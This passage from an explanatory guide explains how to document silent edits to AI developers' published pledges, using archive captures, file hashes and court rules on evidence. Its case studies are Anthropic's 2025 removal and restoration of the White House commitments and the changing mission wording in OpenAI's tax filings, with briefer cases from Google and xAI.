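- Look for the site in Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*, which volunteers maintain and which had a revision on 25 August 2026.

News sites that block web archives make silent edits harder to document, even if every developer allows crawlers, because developers often explain an edit only in a comment to a reporter. If the newspaper later changes its unarchived article, the developer's explanation becomes as hard to prove as the original pledge.

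### Whether someone can alter an archived page

What a reader sees on an archived page can change after the capture, even if nobody alters the archive's stored files. For their 2017 paper *Rewriting History*, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner changed headlines and images in a 2011 capture of the Reuters website. The page had loaded material from a second domain, whose registration had since lapsed. The researchers bought that domain, and the archived page then loaded their content for everyone who opened it. They later switched the demonstration off, and the Internet Archive introduced a defence against this type of attack.

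That attack worked only for whoever controlled the right domain. Kirchner and colleagues studied a case closer to that of a developer and its pledges, where a site's owner wants to control the record of the site's past. They tested eight archives on pages they had built, and every archive was vulnerable to at least one kind of attack.

The Wayback Machine's crawlers all came from a single network registered to the Internet Archive, so a site owner's server could recognise them and send them a different page, or nothing.

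An owner can also plant a script that runs only in the archive. Websites can send a security policy that makes browsers block certain scripts, but archives drop this policy when they republish a page, so a script blocked for ordinary visitors runs in the archived copy. Each time someone opens the capture, that script can fetch new instructions from the owner's server and replace the text on the screen. The owner could therefore remove a pledge from the displayed capture years after the crawler stored it. Seven of the eight archives allowed some change of this kind.

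| Archive | Operator | Could the owner change a capture later, in the 2025 tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Internet Archive | yes |
| Archive.today | unknown | no |
| Perma.cc | Harvard Library Innovation Lab | yes; it has since issued fixes |
| Ghost Archive | unknown | yes |
| Arquivo | Portuguese science foundation | yes |

Archive.today resisted tampering because it strips out scripts and saves only the page as it finally appeared. That makes it a good technical check on the Wayback Machine, but its operator is anonymous, so a party to a lawsuit might find nobody to vouch for its copies.

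This is a reason to use two archives, but not to distrust captures in general. The researchers attacked only their own pages. A developer would have to plant the script before the capture, presumably before it had decided to drop the pledge. The script would also stay in the stored code, where an expert might find it, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this would be hard. Incomplete captures are a much more common problem.

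### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters whatever the length of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no practical way to recover the text from the hash or to find a second file with the same hash.

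If a watchdog saves a page and publishes the file's hash that day, anyone can later recompute the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed since. Publishing the hash, or sending it to an outsider, also shows that the file existed by that date. A hash kept private doesn't prove when the file was made, because a forger could create a file and its hash together later. In either case, the hash doesn't show that the file was a faithful copy of the page.

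The hash has to come from a saved file, not from an archived page on the screen. Aturban and colleagues downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days and computed a hash each time. 88.45% of the pages gave more than one hash, and about one in six of those gave a different hash every time. Scripts, the archives' own banners and the choice of the nearest stored image all changed the result. A mismatch between two such hashes is therefore no evidence of tampering.

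An independent hash would have helped in a 2018 dispute. The American television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with old posts on her blog or with the Internet Archive's copies. The archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban and colleagues point out that its case would have been stronger if an outside service could have verified that the copies had not changed.

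### Captures in court

American courts often accept captures as evidence, but usually only when someone can vouch for them. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires whoever offers an item to produce enough evidence that it is what they claim. For a capture, this means showing how the archive works and that the printout matches its records.

In *Novak v. Tucows*, decided in New York in 2007, the owner of a pet supply business offered Wayback Machine printouts as evidence, with his own affidavit about how the archive collects pages. The court excluded the printouts because the owners and managers of the websites had not corroborated the contents, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Gone But Not Forgotten* (2018).

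The Second Circuit reached a different result in *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), the appeal of an Italian man convicted of computer intrusion. Prosecutors had used captures of websites registered in his name. The Internet Archive's office manager testified about how the archive makes and keeps captures, and compared the prosecutors' screenshots with the archive's own copies. The court held that this was enough to admit the captures as evidence. The defence had been free to question the witness, and the jury could decide how much weight to give the captures.

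Some parties try to avoid needing a witness by asking for judicial notice, in which a judge accepts a fact without proof because nobody could reasonably question its source. The Fifth Circuit rejected this approach for an archived web page in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022). A company had bid $177,500 for a housing module at an online auction and refused to pay. It argued that the auction's terms limited its liability to 20% of the bid, and the trial judge took judicial notice of an archived page containing those terms. The appeals court reversed the judgment because other appeals courts had relied on captures only when a witness knew how reliable the archive was. It concluded that a private archive was not a source "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned".

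The company had also offered a printout of the terms through the auction house's office manager. The court rejected that too, because another company ran the page and the manager could testify only that she had found it on the internet. A watchdog employee who saves a developer's page could face a similar objection, so a statement from the archive is safer than the employee's testimony alone.

Trial courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether to grant judicial notice. According to LexisNexis (2019), the Internet Archive asks lawyers to try judicial notice first, or to get the other side to agree that the capture is genuine. Otherwise it sells affidavits. In 2019 it charged $250 per request, plus $20 or $30 per address and $100 for a notary, so a notarised affidavit for one capture before an edit and one after would have cost $390 to $410.

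Since December 2017, the federal rules have also allowed a qualified person to certify electronic records in writing instead of testifying. One of these rules covers copied files, and the certificate typically relies on the copy's hash matching the original's. This rule would be useful to a watchdog that saved its own copy of a page and recorded the hash at the time.

### A checklist for a finding that will stand

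1. Find the old wording in two independent archives, meaning archives with different operators and different crawlers. Two captures from the Wayback Machine are not independent, since one fault could affect both. If only one archive has the old wording, say so in the report.
2. Capture the current page in both archives on the day of the discovery. The developer may restore the pledge once it receives questions.
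3. Save the old and new versions as files, compute a SHA-256 hash of each, and send the hashes to someone outside the organisation. Note who saved the files, when, and from which country.
4. State the bracket in Universal Time, with the full address of the capture at each end. If the page has a "last updated" date, report whether it falls inside the bracket.
5. Publish the full diff, not only the deleted sentence. Readers need to see what the developer added, because the replacement may contain the same promise in other words.
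6. Search the rest of the site for the pledge, including PDFs and pages with new names. The Wayback Machine does not search the text of captures, but it can list every address it holds for a site, which helps to find a page that has moved. If the pledge turns up elsewhere, use captures of that page to find out whether it was there before the deletion or appeared only after someone complained.

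## Anthropic's 2025 removal of its White House commitments

Anthropic first gathered its voluntary commitments on one web page in November 2024. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported that the page contained 72 promises from the previous 16 months. That period began in July 2023, when Anthropic joined the White House commitments, so the page very probably covered them from the start. The company's policy chief called the page an effort to "walk the walk when you talk the talk" and said it could be the start of a standard for AI providers.

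On the page, Anthropic describes its practices under headings such as "Risk Identification" and "Post-Deployment Monitoring". Each description ends with a line called "Related Commitments", where the company names the pledges that the practice helps to meet. At the foot of the page is a numbered list of the pledges themselves. Two older versions survive as PDFs on Anthropic's servers, and in both the list has the same eight items:

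1. the G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 governments published for AI developers in 2023;
2. the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul;
3. the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a broader set of company promises from the same week;
4. the White House commitments of July 2023;
5. the Munich accord on deceptive AI content in elections;
6. principles for preventing child sexual abuse, from the nonprofit Thorn;
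7. a separate set of White House commitments, from 2024, on image-based sexual abuse;
8. the Christchurch Call, on terrorist and extremist content online.

### The deletion

In late February or early March 2025, Anthropic removed the White House commitments of July 2023 from a page on its website. The Midas Project noticed the removal and described it in a series of posts on X. TechCrunch reported it on 5 March, and People of Color in Tech published *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) a day later.

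That title makes the edit sound narrower than it was. The Midas Project had listed research on bias and discrimination among the things Anthropic deleted, along with a promise to share information about managing AI risks. But Anthropic had removed its reference to the whole set of 2023 commitments, including the pledges on red-teaming and protecting model weights. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought Anthropic was just dropping its diversity language, as several other technology companies were doing at the time.

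Anthropic left its pledge on image-based sexual abuse on the page. That pledge also came from the Biden White House, so the company had not removed every commitment tied to that administration.

The Midas Project also assessed the removal on Watchtower, where it said that little else about Anthropic's internal practice had changed. The group was therefore not accusing the company of stopping its safety work.

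The commitments were still in force at the time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 had not undone them. The paper also explains that one entry on a web page mattered because the White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

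### What Anthropic answered

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in The Midas Project's thread: "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion." He added that the company was working on a fix and continued to follow the commitments. In a statement to TechCrunch, Anthropic said it stood by the commitments and would add a section to the page showing where its progress matched them.

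Neither reply explained why the entry was removed. People of Color in Tech reported Clark as saying that the removal was "not intentional", but those words are the outlet's, not Clark's. The difference matters because someone could truthfully say that the substance had not changed whether they deleted the entry by accident or on purpose, believing that it duplicated other entries.

Outsiders can at least partly check two claims in the replies. If the substance was the same, the page should still describe work on all eight of the 2023 commitments. A later version should also contain the new section if Anthropic made the promised repair.

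### Whether Anthropic repaired the page

Anthropic restored the commitments within 176 days of TechCrunch's report. Its version of 28 August 2025 has "White House's Voluntary Commitments for Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI" as item 04 of the list. Captures from the spring of 2025 would be needed to tell whether the restoration took hours or months.

The promised section is harder to find. The August version has 19 "Related Commitments" lines, and counting the pledges in them gives this result:

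| Pledge | Lines that include it |
|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | 12 |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 10 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 5 |
| Munich accord | 2 |
| Thorn's principles | 2 |
| Christchurch Call | 2 |
| White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse | 1 |
| White House commitments of July 2023 | 0 |

The pledge that Anthropic had deleted and restored is the only one on the list that does not appear in any line. The page also has no separate section matching the company's work to the 2023 text. It shows that Anthropic accepts the commitments, but readers have to do the matching themselves to learn what the company does to meet them.

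The matching takes a few minutes:

| White House commitment (2023) | Closest entry in August 2025 | Pledges Anthropic cites there |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and External Risk Assessments | G7, both Seoul pledges |
| Sharing information about risks | Information Sharing on Risks and Threats | G7, both Seoul pledges |
| Protecting model weights | Cybersecurity safeguards | G7 |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | Post-Deployment Monitoring | G7 |
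| Marking AI-generated content | Transparency of AI Generation | G7, Seoul business pledge |
| Reports on new models | Public Report on AI Systems | G7, both Seoul pledges |
| Research on societal risks | Public Benefit Research and Support | G7, Seoul business pledge |
| AI for major problems | Public Benefit Research and Support | G7, Seoul business pledge |

This evidence supports Clark's claim about substance fairly well, since all eight commitments have a counterpart, but some of the matches are loose. On marking AI-generated content, Anthropic mostly explains that Claude does not produce images and that the company is following the technology. On model weights, it describes a general security programme and a rule that access to models needs two parties, without mentioning weights. Wang and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about this commitment, with an average score of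 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, though Anthropic was not among them.

The table also shows that the full repair would have taken little work. The eight commitments correspond to seven entries, so adding one phrase to each entry would have shown readers where Anthropic's progress matched the 2023 text. Anthropic could answer that the pledges overlap so much that citing the G7 code covers the same ground, and its introduction to the page does mention "considerable overlap". But the G7 code and the Seoul pledges overlap in the same way, and Anthropic cites all three side by side in four of the entries. The company kept the more important part of its promise by restoring the pledge, but the August version shows no sign of the section it said it would add.

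### A PDF with the wrong date

Anthropic dated the other surviving PDF 19 November 2024, and it also lists the White House commitments as item 04. Taken at face value, the date would make this a copy of the page from before the deletion, and the commitments would have been present in November 2024, gone in March 2025 and back in August.

The date cannot be right for the current text. In the PDF, Anthropic says it is certified to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and has launched the Economic Index, its study of how people use Claude at work. Plushcap, a site that indexes technology companies' blog posts, dates the certification announcement to 13 January 2025 and the Economic Index announcement to 10 February. The PDF is titled "Anthropic's Transparency Hub: Voluntary Commitments", and Anthropic introduced the Transparency Hub on 27 February.

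Anthropic most likely published the original page on 19 November, which fits Swift's report a week later, and then kept editing the text without announcing the edits or changing the date. The edits added information and withdrew nothing, so there is little to object to, but they make the date useless as evidence.

The text is therefore from 10 February 2025 at the earliest. Its title means it is probably from 27 February or later, although the page could have been renamed a few days before the announcement. The latest possible date is less clear, but one clue is Anthropic (2025), the company's report to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, on how it follows the G7 code. Anthropic published the report on 22 April 2025, and 36 of its 39 answers refer readers to the Transparency Hub. The headings it cites include "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" and "Security During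 External Testing", both of which are in the misdated PDF. By 28 August the second had become "Cybersecurity During External Testing". The PDF therefore matches the page as it was in April, seven weeks after the deletion, at least in its headings.

So the PDF could show the page just before the deletion or at any time between the repair and late August. On timing alone, the later period is more likely because it could have lasted months. If the text dates from 27 February or after, a copy from before the deletion would have to come from a window of at most six days, ending with TechCrunch's report. But the PDF still uses the name "UK AI Safety Institute", which the British government changed to AI Security Institute in February 2025. This is only weak evidence of an earlier text, since a company that forgot to update a date may have missed the name too.

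The PDF shows that Anthropic's list included the White House commitments at some point after 10 February 2025, but not whether it included them before the deletion, so the PDF should not be used as the "before" copy in a comparison. Its "Related Commitments" lines do not settle this either, because all 19 contain the same pledges as the August lines, so none includes the 2023 commitments.

Another problem is that both PDFs come from Anthropic, the company whose conduct is in question. Nothing suggests that Anthropic altered them, and it had little reason to, since neither makes it look especially good. But an independent capture from the same months would be better evidence than either.

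Unmarked edits also cause a problem for the OECD report, whose answers consist largely of links to the page. Someone who follows those links today reads the current text, which may differ from what the company was reporting in April 2025.

### The page in 2026

Less evidence is available after August 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic continue upholding these principles* includes a copy, fetched on 20 March 2026, of a version of the page dated 29 January 2026. The copy breaks off in the section on identifying risks, long before the list. The wiki's summary describes the page as a set of commitments that Anthropic made "in coordination with the White House in 2023", but this does not settle whether the list was still there. Most of the pledges on the page have nothing to do with the White House, and the person or program that wrote the summary may have been relying on general knowledge of the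 company.

The latest version is dated 23 July 2026. In a text copy of it, the section "List of Voluntary Commitments" contains only a short introduction and links to archived versions. The copy has evidently lost the contents of the list, as happens with lists that open on a click, because all the pledges are missing, including the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic cites repeatedly higher up the page. Reporting this as a second deletion would be a mistake, since the copy doesn't show whether the list includes item 04. A researcher would have to open the list in a browser to find out.

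The rest of the July 2026 text survives in the copy, and the "Related Commitments" lines, of which there are now 20, have changed. Since August 2025, Anthropic has added the Trusted Tech Alliance to seven lines and a set of commitments from New Delhi to two. The White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse still appear in one line, but the July 2023 White House commitments do not appear in any. Anthropic went through the lines and added new pledges where they applied, so it had an obvious occasion to add the 2023 set but did not. In August 2025, their absence could have meant that nobody had got round to the cross-references.

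Anthropic now offers archived versions of the page for each half-year since January 2025. The August PDF falls in the second of these periods, and the misdated PDF would fit the first. If the misdated PDF is the first archive, and if Anthropic made that archive at the end of its period, in June 2025, then it shows the page after the repair. Both assumptions are plausible but uncertain.

The archive for January to June 2026 is the best source for the more recent state of the list, although its caption on the page reads "Archived content from July to December 2025", the same as the previous archive's caption. This is probably a mistake in the caption, but the link could also lead to the wrong file. The date inside the PDF would help if Anthropic kept it current this time.

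The last firm evidence that Anthropic publicly listed the 2023 commitments is therefore from 28 August 2025. It is unclear from the July 2026 text whether Anthropic still lists them.

### Retreat, caution or tidying

The entry's removal has three plausible explanations. Anthropic may have meant to stop following the commitments. It may have kept following them but preferred not to advertise a promise made to the previous administration. Or somebody reorganising the page may have dropped the entry without thinking of it as a promise.

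Of the possible explanations for the removal, a retreat from the commitments is the hardest to reconcile with what followed. If Anthropic had wanted to be free of them, it could easily have said in March 2025 that they belonged to a previous government's policy. Instead, it publicly reaffirmed them twice and later put them back on its list. Its page continued to describe work in all eight areas, and Watchtower saw little change in practice.

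But most of this evidence consists of the company's descriptions of itself, which changed. In the information-sharing section of the misdated PDF, Anthropic writes that it has launched an initiative to fund outside evaluations. In the August version of that section, it writes only that it "may fund" them, although the initiative still appears elsewhere on the page. "We work with independent organizations" on testing became "We have worked with" them, which could be true even if the work had stopped. Other edits went the opposite way, such as the addition in August of three channels through which employees can report safety concerns.

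The page's biggest change for users concerns privacy, which the 2023 commitments also cover. In the misdated PDF, Anthropic says that by default it does not train its models on what users type, including users of the free service. By July 2026, it says that customers can opt out of training. Anthropic announced that change in August 2025, months after the deletion, so it is poor evidence of what the company intended in March.

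Wang and colleagues independently measured companies' practice for the period before the deletion. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined, on what each had published by the end of that year. Anthropic was one of six companies that scored at least 60%, and the average was 53%. Scoring Anthropic again on material from 2025 would show whether it disclosed less after it removed the entry. This would miss unpublished work, and the researchers note that companies often take down old documents, which makes such scoring harder.

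Political caution is a more plausible explanation. In the weeks before the deletion, Trump had revoked Biden's order and signed another that called for AI "free from ideological bias". According to People of Color in Tech, the new order did not mention discrimination, which had been a central concern of the old one. The 2023 commitments came from Biden's White House and included research on bias. Caution would also explain the partial repair, because an entry in a list at the bottom of a long page attracts little attention, while citations under seven separate practices would be prominent.

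Keeping the pledge on image-based sexual abuse is not strong evidence against this. That subject was much less partisan, and Trump signed a law against such images in May 2025.

Caution explains other parts of the record less well. Clark's public reply drew more attention to the commitments than the list ever had. The misdated PDF, the August version and the July 2026 version all refer to research on discrimination, so Anthropic was not hiding its interest in the subject. In its April 2025 report to the OECD, it directed readers to its published results on bias. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, welcomed much of the Trump administration's plan but argued that it still needed transparency standards for AI development and strict export controls. A company willing to say that publicly had less reason to fear one line in a list. But whoever edited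 the page may have been more nervous than the company's leadership.

Of the possible explanations, tidying fits the timing best. Anthropic introduced the Transparency Hub on 27 February, within days of the deletion, and the page's name changed from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" at around the same time. Plushcap's summary of the launch post describes the hub as "a unified framework" for the documentation that different initiatives require. Someone merging overlapping pledges could easily lose an entry, and Clark's references to "confusion" and a "fix" are consistent with such a mistake.

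The cross-references suggest that an editor could have rebuilt the list at the bottom of the page from the "Related Commitments" lines above it. That would have kept the pledge on image-based sexual abuse, which one line includes, and dropped the 2023 commitments, the only one of the eight pledges that no line includes. This is a guess, but it accounts for what vanished and what stayed without supposing a political motive.

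The guess depends on the lines having been the same before the deletion, which no surviving PDF can confirm. If the misdated PDF turned out to show the new hub as it was before the deletion, the White House commitments had survived the reorganisation and somebody removed them in a separate edit a few days later, which would make tidying a much weaker explanation.

On the present evidence, tidying is the most likely of the three explanations and a retreat the least likely. Caution remains possible, perhaps mixed with tidying, since an editor who thought an entry redundant would have had little reason in February 2025 to argue for keeping it. An independent capture of "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" from December 2024 or January 2025, with its "Related Commitments" lines intact, could change this assessment. If those lines already omitted the 2023 commitments, the case for an oversight would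 be strong. If they included them, somebody later removed them from one practice after another, which is difficult to do by accident.

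## Reworded mission statements and stated values

Independent captures from a few key months would probably settle what happened to Anthropic's list. OpenAI's mission statement is better documented because OpenAI has had to submit its wording to the IRS every year.

### A dated record that the company cannot edit

Most large American charities must file Form 990, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still files the form. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in a public database of tax filings, lists nine returns, for 2016 to 2024.

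The form asks for the organisation's mission twice, on the first page and at the start of Part III. An officer signs and dates the form under penalty of perjury, and the IRS then publishes it. A charity can change a return only by filing an amended one, which leaves the original in place. ProPublica warns that its pages may not reflect amended returns, so readers may want to ask the charity for any.

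Tracing a mission statement through these filings takes four steps:

1. Copy the mission from each full return. In the return for 2022, both mission fields contain only "See Schedule O", and OpenAI gives the text in that supplement, near the end.
2. Record the date of the signature as well as the tax year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, so its wording is what OpenAI chose to file in late 2025.
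3. Compare each year with the one before. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, did this by loading the texts into Git, a program that tracks versions of files, so that every change appears as a diff.
4. Search the rest of the return for the same promises, because a charity also describes its work there.

### OpenAI's wording, 2016 to 2024

OpenAI used its first wording even before its first return. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, it told the IRS that its goal was to advance digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI’s long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The returns then went through six versions:

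| Returns for | Main wording | "safe AI technology" | "safely" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole"; "openly share our plans and capabilities" | yes | no | yes |
| 2018, 2019 | the same, without the sentence on sharing plans | yes | no | yes |
| 2020 | "most likely to benefit humanity" | yes | no | yes |
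| 2021 | AI "that benefits humanity" | yes | no | yes |
| 2022, 2023 | AI "that safely benefits humanity" | yes | yes | yes |
| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | no | no | no |

The table's rows for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 match the original returns. Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes filings, has data from the returns for 2016 and 2018, with the 2018 data under the title *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. Intellispect, a similar site, has the text for 2021. The rows for 2017 and 2019 rely on Willison.

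Two of the early changes affected what OpenAI promised. In its tax return for 2018, it dropped its stated wish to share its plans openly. In the return for 2021, it no longer said that it wanted to "help the world build" safe AI technology, and instead said that the company's own goal was to "develop and responsibly deploy" such technology. A year later it added the word "safely".

In its return for 2024, OpenAI replaced the whole paragraph with one sentence. It removed the word "safely", the phrase about financial return, the goal of deploying safe AI responsibly, and the aim of distributing the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible.

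### How the change became known

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed the missing word while reading the new return. He published his account in The Conversation in February 2026, and Tufts republished it as *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. He wrote that the change had gone largely unreported outside "highly specialized outlets". He did not claim to have noticed it first, though some later coverage credits him with doing so.

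Ebrahim argued that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of product safety. He pointed out that the new wording coincided with the restructuring that the company agreed on with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. He also cited a report by the news outlet Platformer that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

The signature dates loosely support his account of the timing. Altman signed the last return with the old wording on 13 November 2024 and the first with the new wording on 17 November 2025, so the two forms alone leave a window of 369 days for the change. The text of the later return narrows this a little. In the return for 2023, OpenAI mentioned a programme called "OpenAI Scholars" and described the nonprofit as the governing body "for all of OpenAI". In the return for 2024, these phrases became "OpenAI Foundation Scholars" and "for all of OpenAI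 Foundation". Somebody had apparently replaced the old name with the new one throughout, which suggests OpenAI was still editing the return around the time of the restructuring. But the mission sentence could be from an earlier draft.

Neither Ebrahim's article nor *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) includes a response from OpenAI to the discovery. Gioino does quote OpenAI saying that it "rephrased" its mission and that the words "changed to serve the same goal", which could be mistaken for a response to Ebrahim. But OpenAI published that statement in December 2024, almost a year before Altman signed the return, and was describing a change from 2019. The statement is still relevant to whether the new sentence was really new.

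### Did every earlier return contain "safely"?

OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement only two returns after adding it. The word appears in just two of the eight earlier IRS returns, those for 2022 and 2023. Gioino writes that it was in every previous filing, which is wrong, as Gioino's own list of the texts shows. The headline's count of changes is also off by one, since six versions make five changes.

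A narrower claim would have been correct. All eight earlier mission statements contained the phrase "safe AI technology", and the 2024 statement does not mention safety. All eight also contained the phrase about financial return, as did the earlier application.

In the same return's section on its achievements in 2024, OpenAI still writes of "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity" when explaining why it set up a safety committee. This passage is not in the 2023 return, so OpenAI added it in the same return that dropped the phrase from the mission statement. The company therefore doesn't seem to have been purging the word "safely" from its documents.

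An earlier deletion from the same section may matter more. In its return for 2022, OpenAI stated that its related companies were "legally bound" to pursue its mission, "such as following uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit" and "unencumbered by profit incentives". In the return for 2023, OpenAI kept the statement that the companies are legally bound to pursue the mission but removed the words about safety and profit. Willison correctly found that the mission statement itself did not change between those two years. Comparing only that field misses the deletion, so the fourth step above is worth the time.

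### Whether the new sentence was new

The main argument against Ebrahim's reading is that OpenAI had used the new sentence publicly for years. Its Charter, a statement of principles released in 2018, already gave the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2019) used the same sentence on 11 March 2019 when it announced its first profit-making company, and two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, used it that day in *The OpenAI Mission*. The sentence was also on the company's website in April 2024, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

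OpenAI therefore had two mission statements for about seven years, one for the public and another for the IRS. The public one never contained "safely" or the phrase about financial return. On this evidence, the simplest explanation for the wording of the 2024 tax filing is that OpenAI changed it to match its website, perhaps because the restructuring required the nonprofit and the new company to use the same mission wording.

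This explanation does not account for the missing safety language. In each of those public texts, a promise about safety closely follows the mission sentence or forms part of it. The Charter continues with an attempt to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and the 2019 announcement with "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". On the tax form, OpenAI copied the mission but left out the safety promise. The form had room for it, since the previous mission statement had been several times longer.

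The explanation also works better for "safely" than for the phrase about financial return. The deletion of "safely" may have been a side effect of replacing the paragraph, but removing the financial phrase fits a real change in how the company works. OpenAI kept that phrase on the form for six years after creating a profit-making subsidiary, and dropped it only when investors were about to get, or had just got, ordinary shares without a cap on profits. By then an officer might reasonably have hesitated to sign a form containing it under penalty of perjury.

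Ebrahim acknowledges that OpenAI still mentions safety on its website, where it says its mission requires advancing AI's "capability, safety, and positive impact in the world". The restructuring agreement also has several safety terms, which bind the company more firmly than the website does.

### Two older cases: core values and "don't be evil"

In October 2023 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI had replaced the core values listed on its careers page. The old values were "Audacious", "Thoughtful", "Unpretentious", "Impact-driven", "Collaborative" and "Growth-oriented". The new ones were "AGI focus", "Intense and scrappy", "Scale", "Make something people love" and "Team spirit".

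Under the old heading "Thoughtful", OpenAI told applicants that it considered the consequences of its work, and none of the new headings replaced this. But under the new heading "AGI focus", it committed to building safe and beneficial AGI, a safety promise that a reader comparing only the headings would have missed. Neither list required the company to do anything specific. The edit is better evidence of the kind of employee OpenAI wanted than of a withdrawn pledge.

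Google's code of conduct for employees had long opened with the motto "Don't be evil" and an explanation of it. In May 2018 the technology site Gizmodo reported that Google had cut the motto from the opening. Captures in the Wayback Machine show the old text on 21 April and the new text on 4 May, so Google made the edit between those dates. The edited code still carried the earlier date of 5 April 2018.

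Google's edit to its code of conduct made the motto "don't be evil" less prominent but did not remove it, although many people remember the edit as the moment Google abandoned the motto. The last line of the code still told employees to remember "don't be evil" and to speak up if they saw something wrong. Google's later rewording of its AI principles removed a much more definite commitment, a promise not to build weapons.

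### Cases at other developers

The most significant recent change was to a company's legal status. Elon Musk's company xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a business with a legal duty to consider the public good as well as its owners' profits. In August 2025 CNBC reported from state records that xAI had ended that status by May 2024. The company had not announced this, and its stated mission of understanding the universe had stayed the same, so a program monitoring its website would not have detected the change.

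Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and files no Form 990, but its certificate of incorporation is available from Delaware for a fee. Willison found copies and called them "much less interesting" than OpenAI's returns. In 2021 Anthropic's stated purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions keep the duty to act responsibly but change the goal to the "long term benefit of humanity".

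Microsoft's mission is to empower people and organisations to achieve more, and Meta's is about human connection. Neither contains a safety pledge, so rewording either would not withdraw one. At Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind, the safety frameworks are more useful to watch than the mission statements.

### What a mission statement binds in law

A nonprofit's legal purpose is the one in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must use its assets for that purpose, and if they don't, the state attorney general can sue them, though members of the public usually can't. *An Open Letter*, published by the campaign Not For Private Gain, argues that OpenAI's founders created a "legally enforceable duty" to favour the public over investors, citing the certificate rather than the tax returns.

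OpenAI restated that certificate in 2020. The purpose clause already included the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, without the word "safely". It also said that the nonprofit "may" support efforts to distribute the technology safely, which permits such support but does not require it. The clause kept a line saying that the corporation was not organised for anyone's private gain. When OpenAI dropped "safely" from its tax form five years later, the word was already absent from the certificate's sentence about benefiting humanity.

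The mission statement on Form 990 has less force because it describes the organisation's purpose and does not set it. Willison correctly writes that it has "actual legal weight", since the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. The form separately asks whether the charity has made significant changes to its governing documents. OpenAI answered no in its 2018 return, which dropped its sentence about openness, according to the data on Civic Intelligence. A lawyer could still use an old mission statement as evidence of what the directors understood their purpose to be, even if a later return omits it.

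The duty is looser for a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI Group, which now runs OpenAI's business. Under Delaware law, its certificate must name a specific public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against the interests of shareholders and other people the company affects. Ebrahim notes that the board decides how to weigh them. He also writes that such a company must report every year to its shareholders and the public, but Delaware's statute requires a report only every two years, and only to shareholders, unless the company's own governing documents require more. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, normally 2%, can sue to enforce the balancing duty, which excludes users and watchdogs. By Ebrahim's figures, the Foundation owns 26% and Microsoft 27%, so either could sue.

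The restructuring agreement makes OpenAI's duty stricter than this. Ebrahim lists three of its terms:

- a safety committee of the Foundation's board can demand measures that may include halting a release;
- on safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission, not financial interests;
- the Foundation appoints all of those directors.

The third term gives the Foundation more control than its 26% stake suggests, although Ebrahim writes that it has given up nearly three-quarters of its control. His stronger objection is that all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they would largely be overseeing themselves.

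The second term makes the mission's exact wording important. Suppose the directors must decide whether to release a powerful model that has failed a safety test. If the mission were to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", they would have trouble justifying the release. If it is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", one director could argue that an unsafe model benefits nobody, and another that a delay would deprive millions of a useful medical tool. Both would be considering only the mission. This is the best argument for Ebrahim's view that the boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety, and it would apply even if OpenAI had never changed its tax form.

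Rewording a mission statement on a website does not change these duties. Anyone who finds a reworded mission should therefore order the certificate and its amendments from the state before reporting that the company has changed its purpose.

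## Military and weapons restrictions that disappeared

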